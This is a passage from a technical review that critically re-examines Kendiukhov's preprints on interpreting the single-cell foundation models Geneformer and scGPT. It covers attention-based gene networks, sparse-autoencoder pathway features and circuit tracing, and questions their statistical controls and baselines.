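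### Recovery of protein interactions and regulation

Kendiukhov's main comparison used 2,000 unperturbed K562 cells and 2,000 highly variable genes. TRRUST lists 175 regulatory pairs among those genes, and STRING lists 2,747 protein associations at the confidence level used here.

| Edge score | AUROC against STRING | AUROC against TRRUST |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 0 | 0.640 | 0.558 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 0.517 | 0.691 |
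| Attention, layer 8 | 0.530 | 0.631 |
| Attention, layer 13 | 0.574 | 0.708 |
| Attention, layer 15 | 0.525 | 0.750 |
| Attention, layer 17 | 0.485 | 0.664 |
| Correlation | 0.562 | 0.649 |

Agreement with STRING is strongest in the first layer (layer 0), and agreement with TRRUST peaks in layer 15. Kendiukhov concludes that early layers specialise in protein interactions and late layers in regulation. The trend exists, but the layers follow it only loosely. Most of the fall in agreement with STRING happens between layers 0 and 1, and agreement partly recovers at layer 13. Agreement with TRRUST is higher in layer 1 than in the last layer.

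Layer 0 is also a special case because its input is each gene's identity and rank in the cell, before any other gene has influenced it. Its weights probably reflect what the model learned about genes in general, and little about the particular cell. That would help them match STRING, which also records general associations.

If all of the roughly 2 million unordered pairs are candidates, an AUROC of 0.75 means that about half a million unlisted pairs rank above the average TRRUST pair, because so few pairs are listed. None of the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs in any layer tested was in TRRUST. But those pairs shared biological pathways more often than expected by chance. In layer 17, the odds ratio was 3.71 for pathways in the KEGG database.

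Smaller models did worse. Attention scores from scGPT and the original Geneformer V1-10M had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.55 against TRRUST in brain tissue, about what guessing gives. But this test may be unable to separate good methods from bad ones. On 500 brain cells, attention scored 0.524, correlation 0.521, and the dedicated network-inference algorithms GENIE3 and GRNBoost2 0.523 and 0.526. Kendiukhov suggests that TRRUST may limit every method because it was drawn from other tissues. Layer 13 of the larger Geneformer did reach 0.694 in brain tissue, so TRRUST is not useless there, and averaging over layers may have hidden some signal in the smaller models.

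### Removing what expression statistics explain

Attention might agree with TRRUST because known targets tend to be genes with distinctive expression. Suppose that most genes in a cell attend strongly to KLF1 because its level varies a lot. GATA1 and KLF1, a true regulatory pair, then get a high score, but so do actin and KLF1. This is possible because the attention weights from each gene must sum to one, but the total attention a gene receives has no such limit.

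*Residualisation* tests for it. Write the edge score as

$$s_{ij} = f(c_i, c_j) + r_{ij},$$

where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are expression statistics of the two genes, such as mean, variance and the share of cells with a zero count. One fits $f$ on four-fifths of the data, predicts the scores in the remaining fifth, and ranks pairs by the residual $r_{ij}$. Whatever the statistics could predict is gone from this ranking.

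In K562, the AUROC of layer-13 attention against TRRUST fell from 0.66 to 0.54 after the control, while that of correlation fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. Attention went from slightly ahead of correlation to clearly behind it.

Kendiukhov describes the fall as a loss of 76 per cent of attention's above-chance signal. That figure uses a linear $f$, which explains only 3 per cent of the variance in the attention scores, so a small component of the scores accounted for most of the agreement. With a more flexible $f$ built from decision trees, the AUROC is 0.554 and the loss is nearer two-thirds, according to the test registry in Kendiukhov's supplement. This test used only 174 listed pairs. By a rough calculation, the sampling error of such an AUROC is about 0.02, so it is hard to tell how much signal remains.

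One objection to the control is that it covers layer 13 but not layer 15, where agreement with TRRUST was highest. A weaker objection is that it removes too much, because regulation makes genes vary and a target's variance may therefore reflect its regulators. But variance does not show which factor regulates the target, and a network has to include that information.

Correlation edges that survive the control aren't necessarily regulatory either. In immune tissue, some donors contributed far more cells than others. When Kendiukhov resampled the data to balance the donors, the correlation changed sign for 17.1 per cent of pairs. In a better-balanced lung dataset, the scores hardly changed.

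### Why 76 per cent can vanish and 97 per cent survive

The same preprint states that 97 per cent of attention's TRRUST signal remains after controlling for the correlation between the two genes' expression. This does not contradict the earlier figure, which comes from a different control. On matched listed and unlisted pairs, the association between attention and TRRUST membership was 0.363 before adjusting for this correlation and 0.353 after.

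The 76 per cent loss comes from controlling for statistics of individual genes. Pairwise correlation can't have been among the covariates, because the correlation scores would then have lost nearly all their signal, and they kept about 91 per cent of it.

In the KLF1 example, actin and KLF1 may be uncorrelated, so adjusting for correlation leaves their high attention score in place, while adjusting for KLF1's variance removes it. A score that mostly reflects properties of single genes will therefore remain after adjusting for correlation but not after adjusting for variance, as was observed.

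The preprint's title is therefore misleading, since it says that attention captures coexpression. Attention's correlation with coexpression was only 0.31 to 0.42 for scGPT and Geneformer, which explains 10 to 18 per cent of the variance. In the supplement, Kendiukhov restates the claim, saying that attention reflects real biology, including regulation, but that these signals are "entirely redundant with gene-level features" for predicting the effects of knockdowns. Agreement with lists of known regulation is a separate test, and for TRRUST "entirely" would be a little too strong, given the residual 0.54 or 0.55.

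### Networks with the same number of targets

TRRUST's pairs are also unevenly spread across transcription factors. In one analysis, it supplied 61 pairs from 18 factors, and three of those factors (GATA1, PPARG and EGR1) accounted for 37 of the pairs. A score can therefore look accurate just by favouring those three.

The control for this is a *degree-preserving null*. Kendiukhov shuffled the list 200 times, so that each factor kept its number of targets but got different ones, and measured how well the original scores matched each shuffled list. The average AUROC was 0.69, against 0.76 for the real list. Chance is 0.5, so 0.19 of the real list's 0.26 above chance remains when the targets are shuffled, and only 0.07 depends on having the right ones.

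These figures are for correlation scores, though they are easy to mistake for attention results because the preprint reports them in a paragraph about attention in K562. The dataset is also unclear. The supplement's overview table lists it as brain, but two later notes list the same 18 factors under immune tissue from the Tabula Sapiens atlas, which seems more likely. For attention in K562, the shuffled list gave 0.63, compared with the observed 0.66, a difference that is just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.046).

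| Control | Edge score | Cells | AUROC against TRRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove expression statistics | attention, layer 13 | K562 | 0.66 before, 0.54 after |
| Remove expression statistics | correlation | K562 | 0.63 before, 0.62 after |
| Remove expression statistics | correlation | brain or immune | 0.76 before, 0.73 after |
| Shuffle targets | attention, layer 13 | K562 | 0.66 real list, 0.63 shuffled |
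| Shuffle targets | correlation | brain or immune | 0.76 real list, 0.69 shuffled |

Scoring each factor separately also removes the advantage a method gets from favouring well-connected factors. In RPE1, the retinal cell line, the mean score over 54 factors was 0.559 for attention and 0.540 for correlation, with a very wide spread. In the analysis with 61 pairs, 7 of the 18 factors scored reliably above chance. One note in the supplement attributes these per-factor results to attention, but they match the correlation analysis. They are also fragile, because 10 of the 18 factors have only one listed target. KLF1 is one of these, so its score of 0.995 is based on the rank of a single gene.

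### Mixed cell types and stratified scores

A regulatory edge may operate in only some of the cells in a sample. Suppose that it produces a correlation of 0.6 in 100 red-cell precursors and none in 900 other cells. Kendiukhov models the pooled score as

$$\rho_{\text{pool}} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}\rho_1 = \frac{100}{1000} \times 0.6 = 0.06,$$

which is easily lost in noise. The same arithmetic applies to attention averaged over cells. For correlation, though, the formula leaves out the association that mixing cell types itself creates, which pooling adds even as it dilutes the edge within each type.

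The evidence that dilution harms attention comes from scGPT runs on kidney data. With the 100 best targets kept for each gene, agreement with TRRUST fell in all nine runs when the number of cells rose from 200 to 1,000. Kendiukhov measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true pairs found. But TRRUST had only 51 pairs among the 1,930 genes, while the networks contained about 193,000 edges. Even a network that found all 51 pairs would have an F1 of about 0.0005, and random choice would find two or three of them. The decline, though consistent, therefore concerns only a few pairs. Over the complete ranking, the AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.93 with more cells.

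Kendiukhov argues that the dilution is specific to attention, because correlation scores improved with more cell types in a controlled experiment. But that experiment used AUROC, and attention had also improved with more cells by that measure. The experiment changed both the score, from attention to correlation, and the measure used to evaluate it, so it can't show which change caused the difference.

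The proposed remedy is *Cell-State Stratified Interpretability*, or CSSI. It has three steps:

1. Group cells that lie close together in the model's internal representation.
2. Compute the edge scores within each group.
3. Combine the groups by taking, for example, the highest or the average score for each pair.

In the example above, the precursors would form their own group, and taking the maximum would recover the 0.6.

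According to the preprint, CSSI improves recovery from attention by up to 1.85 times in brain data, but the details don't support this. The methods section describes computing Spearman correlations in each group, not attention. The 1.85 figure most likely comes from simulated data. In the supplement's table of CSSI results, 600 simulated cells in six states gave an F1 of 0.486 when pooled and 0.900 with CSSI, which is the same 1.85-fold gain. Those runs also used the true state of each cell, which is unknown in real tissue.

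The gains shrink as the data become more realistic. With real labels for eight types of blood cell, CSSI found all 22 known immune edges and pooling found 19, a 1.16-fold gain that was not significant after correction. In a test with 15 cell types in realistic proportions, CSSI had a clear lead at 200 cells but none at 5,000. On real Geneformer attention from the 497 brain cells, the largest gain in AUROC was 0.060, in layer 8. Layer 13, the best layer, did not improve. The gain averaged about 0.015 over the 18 layers, even though the table reports the best version of CSSI for each layer. For attention, choosing the layer matters much more than separating the cells.

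The gains may still be real. Random groups did not produce them, and in the blood cells pooling missed some edges specific to one cell type, such as RORC acting on IL17A in a subset of T cells. CSSI may well help with correlation networks from small, mixed samples, where it performed about as well as an aggregation in the style of SCENIC, an established method.

### The case for attention-derived networks

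Geneformer's best layer agrees with TRRUST better than correlation computed on the same cells does (0.75 against 0.65), although Kendiukhov identified that layer by looking at all 18. Attention is also fast to extract from a trained model. It took 0.1 seconds in the brain comparison, while the two dedicated algorithms needed 89 to 127 seconds for the same accuracy.

Geneformer and scGPT may be poorly suited to inferring gene networks. Researchers mostly at the Institut Pasteur built *scPRINT* for that purpose, with different training tasks and a different architecture. They trained it on more than 50 million cells and reported in *Nature Communications* in April 2025 that it infers gene networks better than the state of the art on their benchmarks. This is the strongest published claim in favour of the approach, though it comes from the model's developers. A lead over other methods does not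 by itself rule out the explanations above, since a model can also score higher by being better at identifying highly variable genes or well-connected factors. Ruling that out would require running the same two controls on scPRINT's scores.

*Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026), a newer benchmark from another group, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is less favourable to existing models. It tests regulatory predictions on genes and datasets that were not used to develop them. It describes the performance of single-cell foundation models as "far from satisfactory" and attributes this to training by reconstruction, which often fails to capture regulatory signals explicitly. This agrees with the argument from X and Y in the previous section, where filling gaps rewarded both directions equally. The researchers still think that such models contain regulatory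 knowledge that generalises, and they propose a framework to extract it, so they have some interest in finding current methods poor. But the benchmark is useful support because it is independent of Kendiukhov's data and code.

### What agreement with a list can show

Missing entries do less harm to an AUROC than one might expect. Suppose that a share $f$ of the unlisted pairs are really regulatory, and that they score like the listed ones. A true AUROC of $A$ then appears as

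$$(1-f)A + 0.5f.$$

If the true AUROC is $A = 0.75$ and 2 per cent of the pairs that TRRUST doesn't list are real, the measured AUROC is 0.745, so random gaps in TRRUST can't explain why the AUROCs are modest.

Gaps in TRRUST matter far more at the top of the ranking. Under the same assumption, there would be about 40,000 real pairs among the 2,000 genes in K562, and TRRUST would list 175 of them. Even if all of the 1,000 top-scoring pairs were real, TRRUST would list only about four. Finding none is discouraging, but many of the pairs could still be real. The gaps are also not random. The degree-preserving control accounts for the extra entries for well-studied factors, but biologists may also have preferred to test certain kinds of target, which it doesn't account for.

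The list of known regulation would favour coexpression if researchers first noticed some of its pairs because the genes were coexpressed. Finding those pairs again from coexpression would prove little. Kendiukhov checked this by keeping only the entries labelled as activation or repression, which require more direct experiments. On the immune data, this cut the 61 pairs to 33. The overall AUROC fell from 0.764 to 0.736 and the mean over factors from 0.692 to 0.682, so the result does not depend on the weaker entries. But filtering by type of evidence can't correct for researchers choosing which pairs to test based on coexpression, because a good experiment can confirm those pairs too.

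Agreement with TRRUST is also weak evidence that attention captures the direction of regulation. Correlation is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish GATA1 acting on KLF1 from the reverse, yet it still reached 0.649 in K562. A better test would check whether attention scores the true direction of each listed pair higher than its reversal. A symmetric score would do no better than chance on this test, and neither would a model that learned each association equally well in both directions.

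Kendiukhov tried to recover the direction of regulation from time order, using correlation-based methods on three lineages of immune cells. Sequencing gives only snapshots, so the cells were arranged along an estimated path of development to check whether each factor changed before its target. Only 12 of 56 well-known pairs showed the expected order, which was no better than the result for random gene pairs.

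## Internal features that match known biological pathways

A sparse-autoencoder feature picks out a group of genes, whereas an attention score applies to a pair. Kendiukhov's March 2026 atlases of Geneformer and scGPT show that many of these groups match pathways in biological databases. The matches are good evidence that the models distinguish groups of related genes, but a group doesn't specify which genes affect which others.

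### From activity to a pathway label

For each of Geneformer's 18 layers, Kendiukhov recorded the residual stream at every gene position in 2,000 unperturbed K562 cells and trained an autoencoder on a million of the resulting vectors. Each autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct the vectors accurately, using at most 32 features per position. This training used no database, so the autoencoders' groups of genes can't have come from one.

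The labels come afterwards:

1. Average the feature's activity over all the positions that a given gene occupies, and list the 20 genes with the highest averages.
2. Count how many of the 20 belong to each known gene set, such as a pathway in Gene Ontology, KEGG or Reactome, or a factor's targets in TRRUST.
3. Use Fisher's exact test to calculate how often 20 random genes would overlap the set as much, then correct for the number of tests.

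A feature counts as annotated if at least one match survives the correction.

The top genes of feature 3717 in layer 0 include CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK, which are all active as a cell prepares to divide, and Kendiukhov labels it as a feature for that stage of the cell cycle. To illustrate the test with invented numbers, 8 of the feature's 20 genes might belong to a set of 200 among 10,000 genes. Random draws of 20 genes would contain 0.4 genes from that set on average, and would reach 8 only about twice in a billion draws.

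| | Geneformer V2-316M | scGPT whole-human |
|---|---|---|
| Cells used for the autoencoders | 2,000 K562 cells | 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells |
| Possible features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Active features, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Annotated features | 43,241 (52.4%) | 7,595 (31.0%) |
| Groups of features active together | 141 | 76 |

Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT's continuous inputs may spread information more evenly across features and so lower its annotation rate. But the autoencoders' data also came from different cells, one leukaemia line for Geneformer and 56 cell types for scGPT, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the cells.

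In Geneformer, the annotation rate is highest in layer 0, at 58.6 per cent. It falls to 45.4 per cent in layer 8, rises to 56.2 per cent in layer 11 and ends at 47.0 per cent. Kendiukhov interprets this as a hierarchy, with molecular machinery in the early layers and more abstract computation in the middle. The peak in layer 0 could also have a simpler explanation. Each gene has been through only one round of attention by then, so much of the grouping may already be present in the vector the model learned for each gene, which contains no information about the particular cell.

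### What a match shows

CDK1 and CDC20 affect each other. The CDK1 protein helps switch on a complex that CDC20 activates, and that complex then destroys a protein CDK1 needs to work. Feature 3717 doesn't represent these effects, because it has only one activity value at each gene position, and that value is high for both genes. If the effects ran in the opposite direction, or if a third gene switched both genes on, the feature could have the same 20 genes and the same label.

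We should expect such a match from coexpression alone, because coexpressed genes tend to share database terms. A model that learns which genes are expressed together will give those genes similar vectors. An autoencoder can then reconstruct the vectors efficiently with a shared direction, and the top genes for that direction will overlap with a pathway. None of these steps requires information about which genes regulate which.

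Matches with TRRUST look more promising because TRRUST records regulation, but they show only that a feature groups genes with a common regulator, and such genes are often coexpressed for that reason. These matches make up only 2,222 (0.7 per cent) of Geneformer's 336,067 significant matches with pathways and target lists, partly because many transcription factors have few listed targets.

In layer 11, 64.5 per cent of the features have a known transcription factor among their top genes, but this is weak evidence that the features match known biological pathways. If one gene in 20 were a transcription factor, 64 per cent of random lists of 20 genes would include at least one.

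A feature's label can name a process that wasn't happening in the cells. Feature 1116 in layer 0 is labeled "B cell activation", and its top genes include ARL6IP4, SQSTM1 and JAK1. The overlap with the gene set may be real, but the autoencoder was trained only on data from K562 cells, which are not B cells and so can't have been undergoing B cell activation.

Kendiukhov concludes that the features encode coexpression and pathway structure but very little regulation, based partly on how the features respond to knockdown cells.

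### Groups of features active together

Kendiukhov also looked for features that tend to be active at the same positions. The measure is pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}.$$

Two features that are each active at 1 per cent of positions would coincide at 0.01 per cent by chance. If they coincide at 0.16 per cent, their PMI is 4. A clustering algorithm divides the network of high-PMI pairs into groups. The six groups in Geneformer's layer 0 correspond to the cell cycle, immune signalling, metabolism, translation, protein quality control, and the cytoskeleton.

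The totals of 141 and 76 sum the groups across layers, so a cell-cycle group that recurs in several layers counts once for each. Geneformer has 6 to 12 groups per layer and scGPT has 5 to 7. Kendiukhov takes the similar numbers as a sign that biology, more than the model, determines how many programmes there are. But the number of groups also depends on the algorithm's resolution setting, which controls how finely it divides a network, and Kendiukhov used the same pipeline for both models.

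Each position is one gene in one cell, so two features are active together when they respond to the same gene in that cell. This is different from two processes running in the same cell. Features with overlapping gene lists will tend to be grouped together and share labels, so the groups are weak additional evidence of biological organisation.

Kendiukhov is cautious about using feature groups to interpret unannotated features. Between 95 and 98.5 per cent of unannotated features share a group with annotated ones, but this is hard to avoid when nearly every feature falls into one of a dozen or fewer groups.

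### The comparison with singular value decomposition

According to the preprint, 99.8 per cent of Geneformer's features are invisible to singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard linear method that finds perpendicular axes in the data, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. Kendiukhov counted a feature as matched if its cosine with any of the first 50 axes in each layer was above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Only 189 of the 82,525 features matched.

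Very few features could have matched. If the feature directions $d_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors, then for any axis $v$

$$\sum_k (v\cdot d_k)^2 \le 1.$$

Each match uses up more than $0.7^2 = 0.49$ of this total, so at most two features can match one axis. Fifty axes can therefore match at most 100 of the 4,608 features in a layer, or 2.2 per cent. At least 97.8 per cent would have counted as invisible whatever the model had learned, so the 99.8 per cent figure mostly reflects the design of the test. The limit is approximate because 4,608 directions can't all be perpendicular in 1,152 dimensions, but the features are close to it on average, with a mean absolute cosine of only 0.033 to 0.040. The fall from 41 matches in layer 0 to 2 in layer 14 may still reflect a difference between the layers.

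The 1,152 SVD axes together span the residual stream, so every feature is a combination of them, and "invisible" is also the wrong word for a feature that matches no single axis. For example, a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to each of four axes lies entirely within their span, since 4 × 0.25 = 1, yet it would fail the test. The result doesn't support Kendiukhov's warning that linear probing may miss much of what a model has learned, because a linear probe learns its own direction for each label and doesn't depend on the SVD axes.

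Two other figures in the preprint seem stronger than they are. It reports that 98.7 per cent of the database terms occur only among the unmatched features, which is unsurprising when nearly all features are unmatched. It also reports that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70. That count combines 18 layers, each with its own 1,152 dimensions. Within a layer the ratio is 4, which Kendiukhov set by choosing the size of the autoencoder.

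Among the unmatched features, 52.5 per cent have annotations, compared with 14.3 per cent of the matched ones. The largest axes of variation therefore seem less related to known pathways, perhaps because they track something simpler, such as a gene's rank.

### What a random model would score

An annotation rate of 52.4 per cent is hard to judge without knowing what rate the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed how much this baseline can matter in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with weights replaced by random numbers. A second language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of where the feature was active, then used the explanation to identify where else the feature was active.

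For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the gap was wider in the smallest models. The scores fell to near chance only when the input for each occurrence of a word was fresh random noise. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve or even strengthen. They also found that features from random models tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while those from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. The scores did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models.

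Kendiukhov reports no such control for Geneformer or scGPT. The results might support the atlases. If a feature responds to a single gene, the other 19 genes on its list have no particular reason to share a pathway, so the annotation rate may separate trained from random models better than the scores for Pythia did. The most useful control would keep Geneformer's learned gene vectors and randomise everything else, as Heap and colleagues did in one variant. If the annotation rate stayed near 52 per cent, most of the matches would come from those vectors rather than from what the layers compute.

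The other missing control is a test on raw expression data. One could run the same test on an autoencoder trained directly on the expression table or, more simply, on lists of each gene and its 19 closest correlates. This would show how often coexpression matches a pathway without any foundation model.

The result also depends on the background genes, which the methods section does not specify. If the background for Fisher's test includes genes that K562 cells do not express, almost any 20 expressed genes will look enriched for housekeeping pathways. Running the test on random lists of expressed genes would measure this effect.

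*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* includes one baseline that the atlases lack, which is a comparison with the model's raw activations. The autoencoder was trained on one layer of AIDO.Cell, another transformer, using a blood-cell dataset. About 64 per cent of its features had significant Gene Ontology annotations, against about 34 per cent of the raw activations. Because the raw activations also come from a trained model, the comparison can't show how much of the signal was already in the expression data.

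In the circuit-tracing paper, Kendiukhov shuffled annotations among the features of a layer. This tests whether linked features share terms, but it doesn't test the annotation rate itself. The paper also measures the bias from studying only well-annotated features, which are concentrated in housekeeping biology such as the cell cycle and RNA processing. Selecting them roughly doubled the share of links between features with a term in common.

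### Features found by other groups

Other researchers have found similar features with different methods. Schuster (2025), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, developed an automated way to link features to gene sets. Schuster also tested autoencoders on simulated data. The variables that generated this data are known, so one can check whether the features recover them, which pathway labels don't allow.

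Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, studied scGPT and scVI, a smaller model with a different architecture. They trained autoencoders on the single vector that each model produces for a whole immune cell, and chose the genes for each feature by intervention. For a cell $x$ in which feature $i$ is active, they found the most similar cell $x'$ in which it is not. They then replaced the expression of one gene at a time with its value in $x'$ and measured the change:

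$$a_g = z_i(x) - z_i(x \text{ with gene } g \text{ taken from } x').$$

The result is an average over the 10 cells in which the feature was most active and three similar cells for each. Swapping the highest-scoring genes changed the features more than swapping genes chosen by ordinary differential expression.

Unlike a list of a feature's most active genes, this method identifies what the feature depends on inside the model. It doesn't show what the genes do in the cell. A model can use CDC20 to detect cell division whether CDC20 causes division or only accompanies it. Swapping one gene at a time may also miss genes that can substitute for one another, as coexpressed genes often can.

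Claye and colleagues then asked an immunologist to interpret 20 random features and 20 random neurons from each model, without knowing which were which. The features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but for nearly half of the features, neither the expert nor an automated pathway test could find an interpretation. The study was small, with one expert and 80 items. Gaps in the databases are part of the problem. Gene Ontology lists no process for 270 of the 1,200 genes in scGPT's input, or for 5,113 of the 8,000 in scVI's. The researchers warn of a streetlight effect, in which interpretation is biased towards what biologists have already studied.

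They also found cell-cycle features in scGPT, including one much like feature 3717 that the expert labelled "active mitotic program". A simple classifier using all the features identified a cell's phase with 49 per cent accuracy, compared with 48 per cent using the model's original neurons and 33 per cent by guessing. The autoencoder had made the same information easier to read without adding to it. The low accuracy may be because only 8 of the 97 standard marker genes were in the input.

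It is less clear how far features carry over from one dataset to another. Claye and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on two immune atlases and matched their features by direction. The match was closer for scVI than for scGPT, perhaps because scGPT's inputs from the two atlases shared only 250 genes. Some matched features had different top genes but a similar meaning. One pair shared none of their top 10 genes, though the genes came from the same family.

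The October 2025 version of *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* describes a related problem in scGPT and scFoundation. Many features captured cell types in several studies but often did not combine them into one general representation. A feature may then partly reflect which laboratory produced the cells. A pathway label would not reveal this, because it depends only on the feature's top genes.

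## Interventions inside the model

A feature's gene list shows where the feature is active, but not what the model uses it for. To find that out, Kendiukhov switched off features in Geneformer and scGPT, one at a time, and recorded which later features changed. This method, *circuit tracing*, gives the edges of a directed graph of each model's features.

### How circuit tracing works

For one source feature $f$ in layer $s$, the procedure is:

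1. Run the model on a cell and record the residual stream $h^{(\ell)}$ after every layer $\ell$.
2. Encode the stream at layer $s$ with that layer's autoencoder, set the feature's activity $z_f$ to zero, and decode. The result differs from the ordinary reconstruction by $-z_f v_f$, where $v_f$ is the feature's direction. Add only this difference to the original stream, so that $h^{(s)}_{\text{abl}} = h^{(s)} - z_f v_f$.
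3. Run the remaining layers on the altered stream.
4. Encode the clean and altered streams at each later layer and compute the change in every feature $j$, which is $\Delta_j = z_j(h^{(\ell)}_{\text{abl}}) - z_j(h^{(\ell)})$.
5. Repeat for 200 cells, then divide the average change by its standard deviation across cells:

$$d_j = \frac{\bar\Delta_j}{s_j}.$$

An edge counts if $|d_j|$ is above 0.5 and $d_j$ has the same sign in more than 70 per cent of cells. Adding only the difference in step 2 keeps the part of the stream that the autoencoder can't reconstruct, so the ablation doesn't damage the model in unrelated ways.

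With 200 cells, an average change of half a standard deviation is about seven standard errors from zero, so random variation between cells is unlikely to produce an edge. But dividing by the standard deviation hides the size of the change. A target that falls by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, has a $d$ of −1, while one that falls by 2, with a standard deviation of 4, has a $d$ of only −0.5. Kendiukhov describes edges with $|d|$ above 1 as strong, but a high $|d|$ shows that the change is consistent across cells, not that it is large.

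The names for the signs are also easy to misread. Kendiukhov calls an edge with negative $d$ "inhibitory", but a negative $d$ means that the target became less active when the source was removed. The source had been supporting the target, which a biologist would call activation. About 80 per cent of the edges in the main Geneformer graph have a negative $d$. A positive $d$ means that the target became more active when the source was removed. Some of these rises may come from the autoencoder, which keeps only the 32 largest activities at each position, so when one feature drops out, another has to take its place.

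An edge also doesn't require any later layer to have computed something from the source. Each layer adds its update to the stream, so apart from some rescaling, the missing $z_f v_f$ is still missing many layers later. Even if every later layer ignored it, the input to feature $j$ would change by

$$-z_f\,(w_j \cdot v_f),$$

where $w_j$ is the direction that the later autoencoder uses to detect $j$. A small overlap between the two directions could be enough for an edge, since $d$ ignores size. Overlap between random directions would raise targets as often as it lowered them, so it can't explain why 80 per cent fall. Overlap between related directions could. This may be why the effects last so long. Features ablated in layer 0 still have about 58 edges each into layer 17. Computing this product for every edge would show how many edges depend on later computation.

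### Effects on the model's predictions

In the atlas study, Kendiukhov also measured how individual features affect Geneformer's output. The test ablated 50 well-annotated features in layer 11, using 200 cells for each, and compared the change in output scores at genes matching the feature's annotation with the change at all other genes:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\bar\Delta_{\text{target}}|}{|\bar\Delta_{\text{other}}|}.$$

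The median specificity was 2.36. Specificity exceeded 2 for 30 features and exceeded 10 for six of them, so ablating a feature tends to disturb predictions about the kind of gene it represents.

The design makes this result more likely. Ablation changes the stream only at positions where the feature is active, and the annotation comes from the genes where it is most active, so the disturbance starts concentrated on the target genes. The formula also averages the changes before taking the absolute value, so increases and decreases cancel. If half of the other genes rose by 0.2 and half fell by 0.2, the denominator would be zero and the specificity infinite, even though every one of those genes changed.

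The highest specificity score, 114.5, belongs to a feature labelled "negative regulation of cell differentiation". Ablating it changed the target scores by only −0.208, but the average change elsewhere was about 0.002. Ablating a mitotic-spindle feature had a much larger effect on its targets, −2.799, but its specificity was only 7.6. A useful control would be to subtract a random direction of the same size at the same positions.

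In scGPT, the median specificity of 50 features in layer 7 was 0.98, and no feature exceeded 2. Kendiukhov hadn't kept the cells' expression values from the earlier step and entered 1.0 for every gene instead, so the model had no information about which genes were highly expressed. The result therefore isn't good evidence that scGPT's features are less specific than Geneformer's.

### The traced graphs

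Kendiukhov traced circuits under four conditions. The multi-tissue autoencoders were trained on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of human tissues. For Geneformer, these autoencoders cover only four layers.

| | Geneformer, K562 cells, K562 autoencoders | Geneformer, K562 cells, multi-tissue autoencoders | Geneformer, Tabula Sapiens cells, multi-tissue autoencoders | scGPT, Tabula Sapiens cells |
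|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features ablated | 120 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Edges | 52,116 | 8,298 | 5,098 | 31,380 |
| Average size of $d$ | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.40 |
| Edges with negative $d$ | 80.1% | 79.9% | 89.4% | 65.5% |
| Edges sharing an annotation | 52.9% | 68.8% | 68.5% | 53.0% |

The edge counts add up to 96,892, the total that Kendiukhov reports, but they conflict with other counts in the same paper. The edges from the four source layers sum to 164,872 for the main Geneformer graph, not 52,116, and to 102,547 for scGPT, not 31,380. The larger figures are more plausible. Seven scGPT features that Kendiukhov lists as hubs have 30,777 edges in total, which would leave only 603 of the 31,380 for the other 83 features. The smaller totals may count a filtered subset, but the methods section describes the graph as the union of all significant edges. The analyses of annotations and of agreement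 between models use the smaller totals, so it is unclear which edges those analyses cover.

Kendiukhov describes the graph as "a reliable map of biology" at the level of processes such as DNA repair, but not at the level of individual genes. The evidence is coactivity, the order of processes across layers, shared annotations and agreement between the two models.

### Overlap with coactive features

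Kendiukhov compared the targets found by ablation with the features in the same layer that were active at the same positions as some earlier feature more often than expected by chance. The overlap was over 90 per cent, and Kendiukhov concludes that this validates both methods.

But nearly every feature was coactive with something. Each layer has 4,608 features, so one can calculate the overlap expected from a random set of targets.

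| Source and target layers | Ablation targets that are also coactive | Share of all features that are coactive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.7% | 91.3% |

The overlap is at most 1.6 percentage points above chance. Some features were never active on the test positions, so they could hardly have been targets. Excluding them raises the overlap expected by chance to 89.6, 95.0 and 91.8 per cent, which puts two of the three observed overlaps slightly below chance.

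The comparison also included no individual edges, because the two analyses shared no source features and only their lists of targets could overlap. The result therefore can't show that ablation edges merely reflect coactivity either. One could test this by checking whether the later features that responded to an ablation were more coactive with the ablated feature than those that didn't respond.

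### DNA repair and the cell cycle

A cell with damaged DNA stops dividing until it has repaired the damage. Kendiukhov found 300 edges from features for DNA damage and repair to features for the cell cycle, all running from an earlier layer to a later one. Kendiukhov takes this as confirmation that the order of the layers reflects the order of events in the cell.

Ablating a feature in layer 5 can't change layer 4, so all 96,892 edges had to run from earlier layers to later ones, including any from the cell cycle to DNA repair. A useful test would compare the number of edges from DNA repair to the cell cycle with the number in the reverse direction, but Kendiukhov doesn't report the second number. The paper does list 499 pairs of processes with edges in both directions. A fair comparison would also have to account for how many features for each process were ablated, and in which layers.

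One prominent example depends on a doubtful label. In the circuit-tracing paper, feature 3717 in layer 0 is labeled as DNA repair, and its edge to a kinetochore feature in layer 6 ($d$ = −3.47) is interpreted as damaged DNA halting cell division. (The kinetochore attaches chromosomes to the machinery that separates them.) In the atlas, however, the same feature is labeled as the cell-cycle feature described in the previous section. With that label, the edge connects one aspect of cell division to another and does not show DNA repair acting on the cell cycle.

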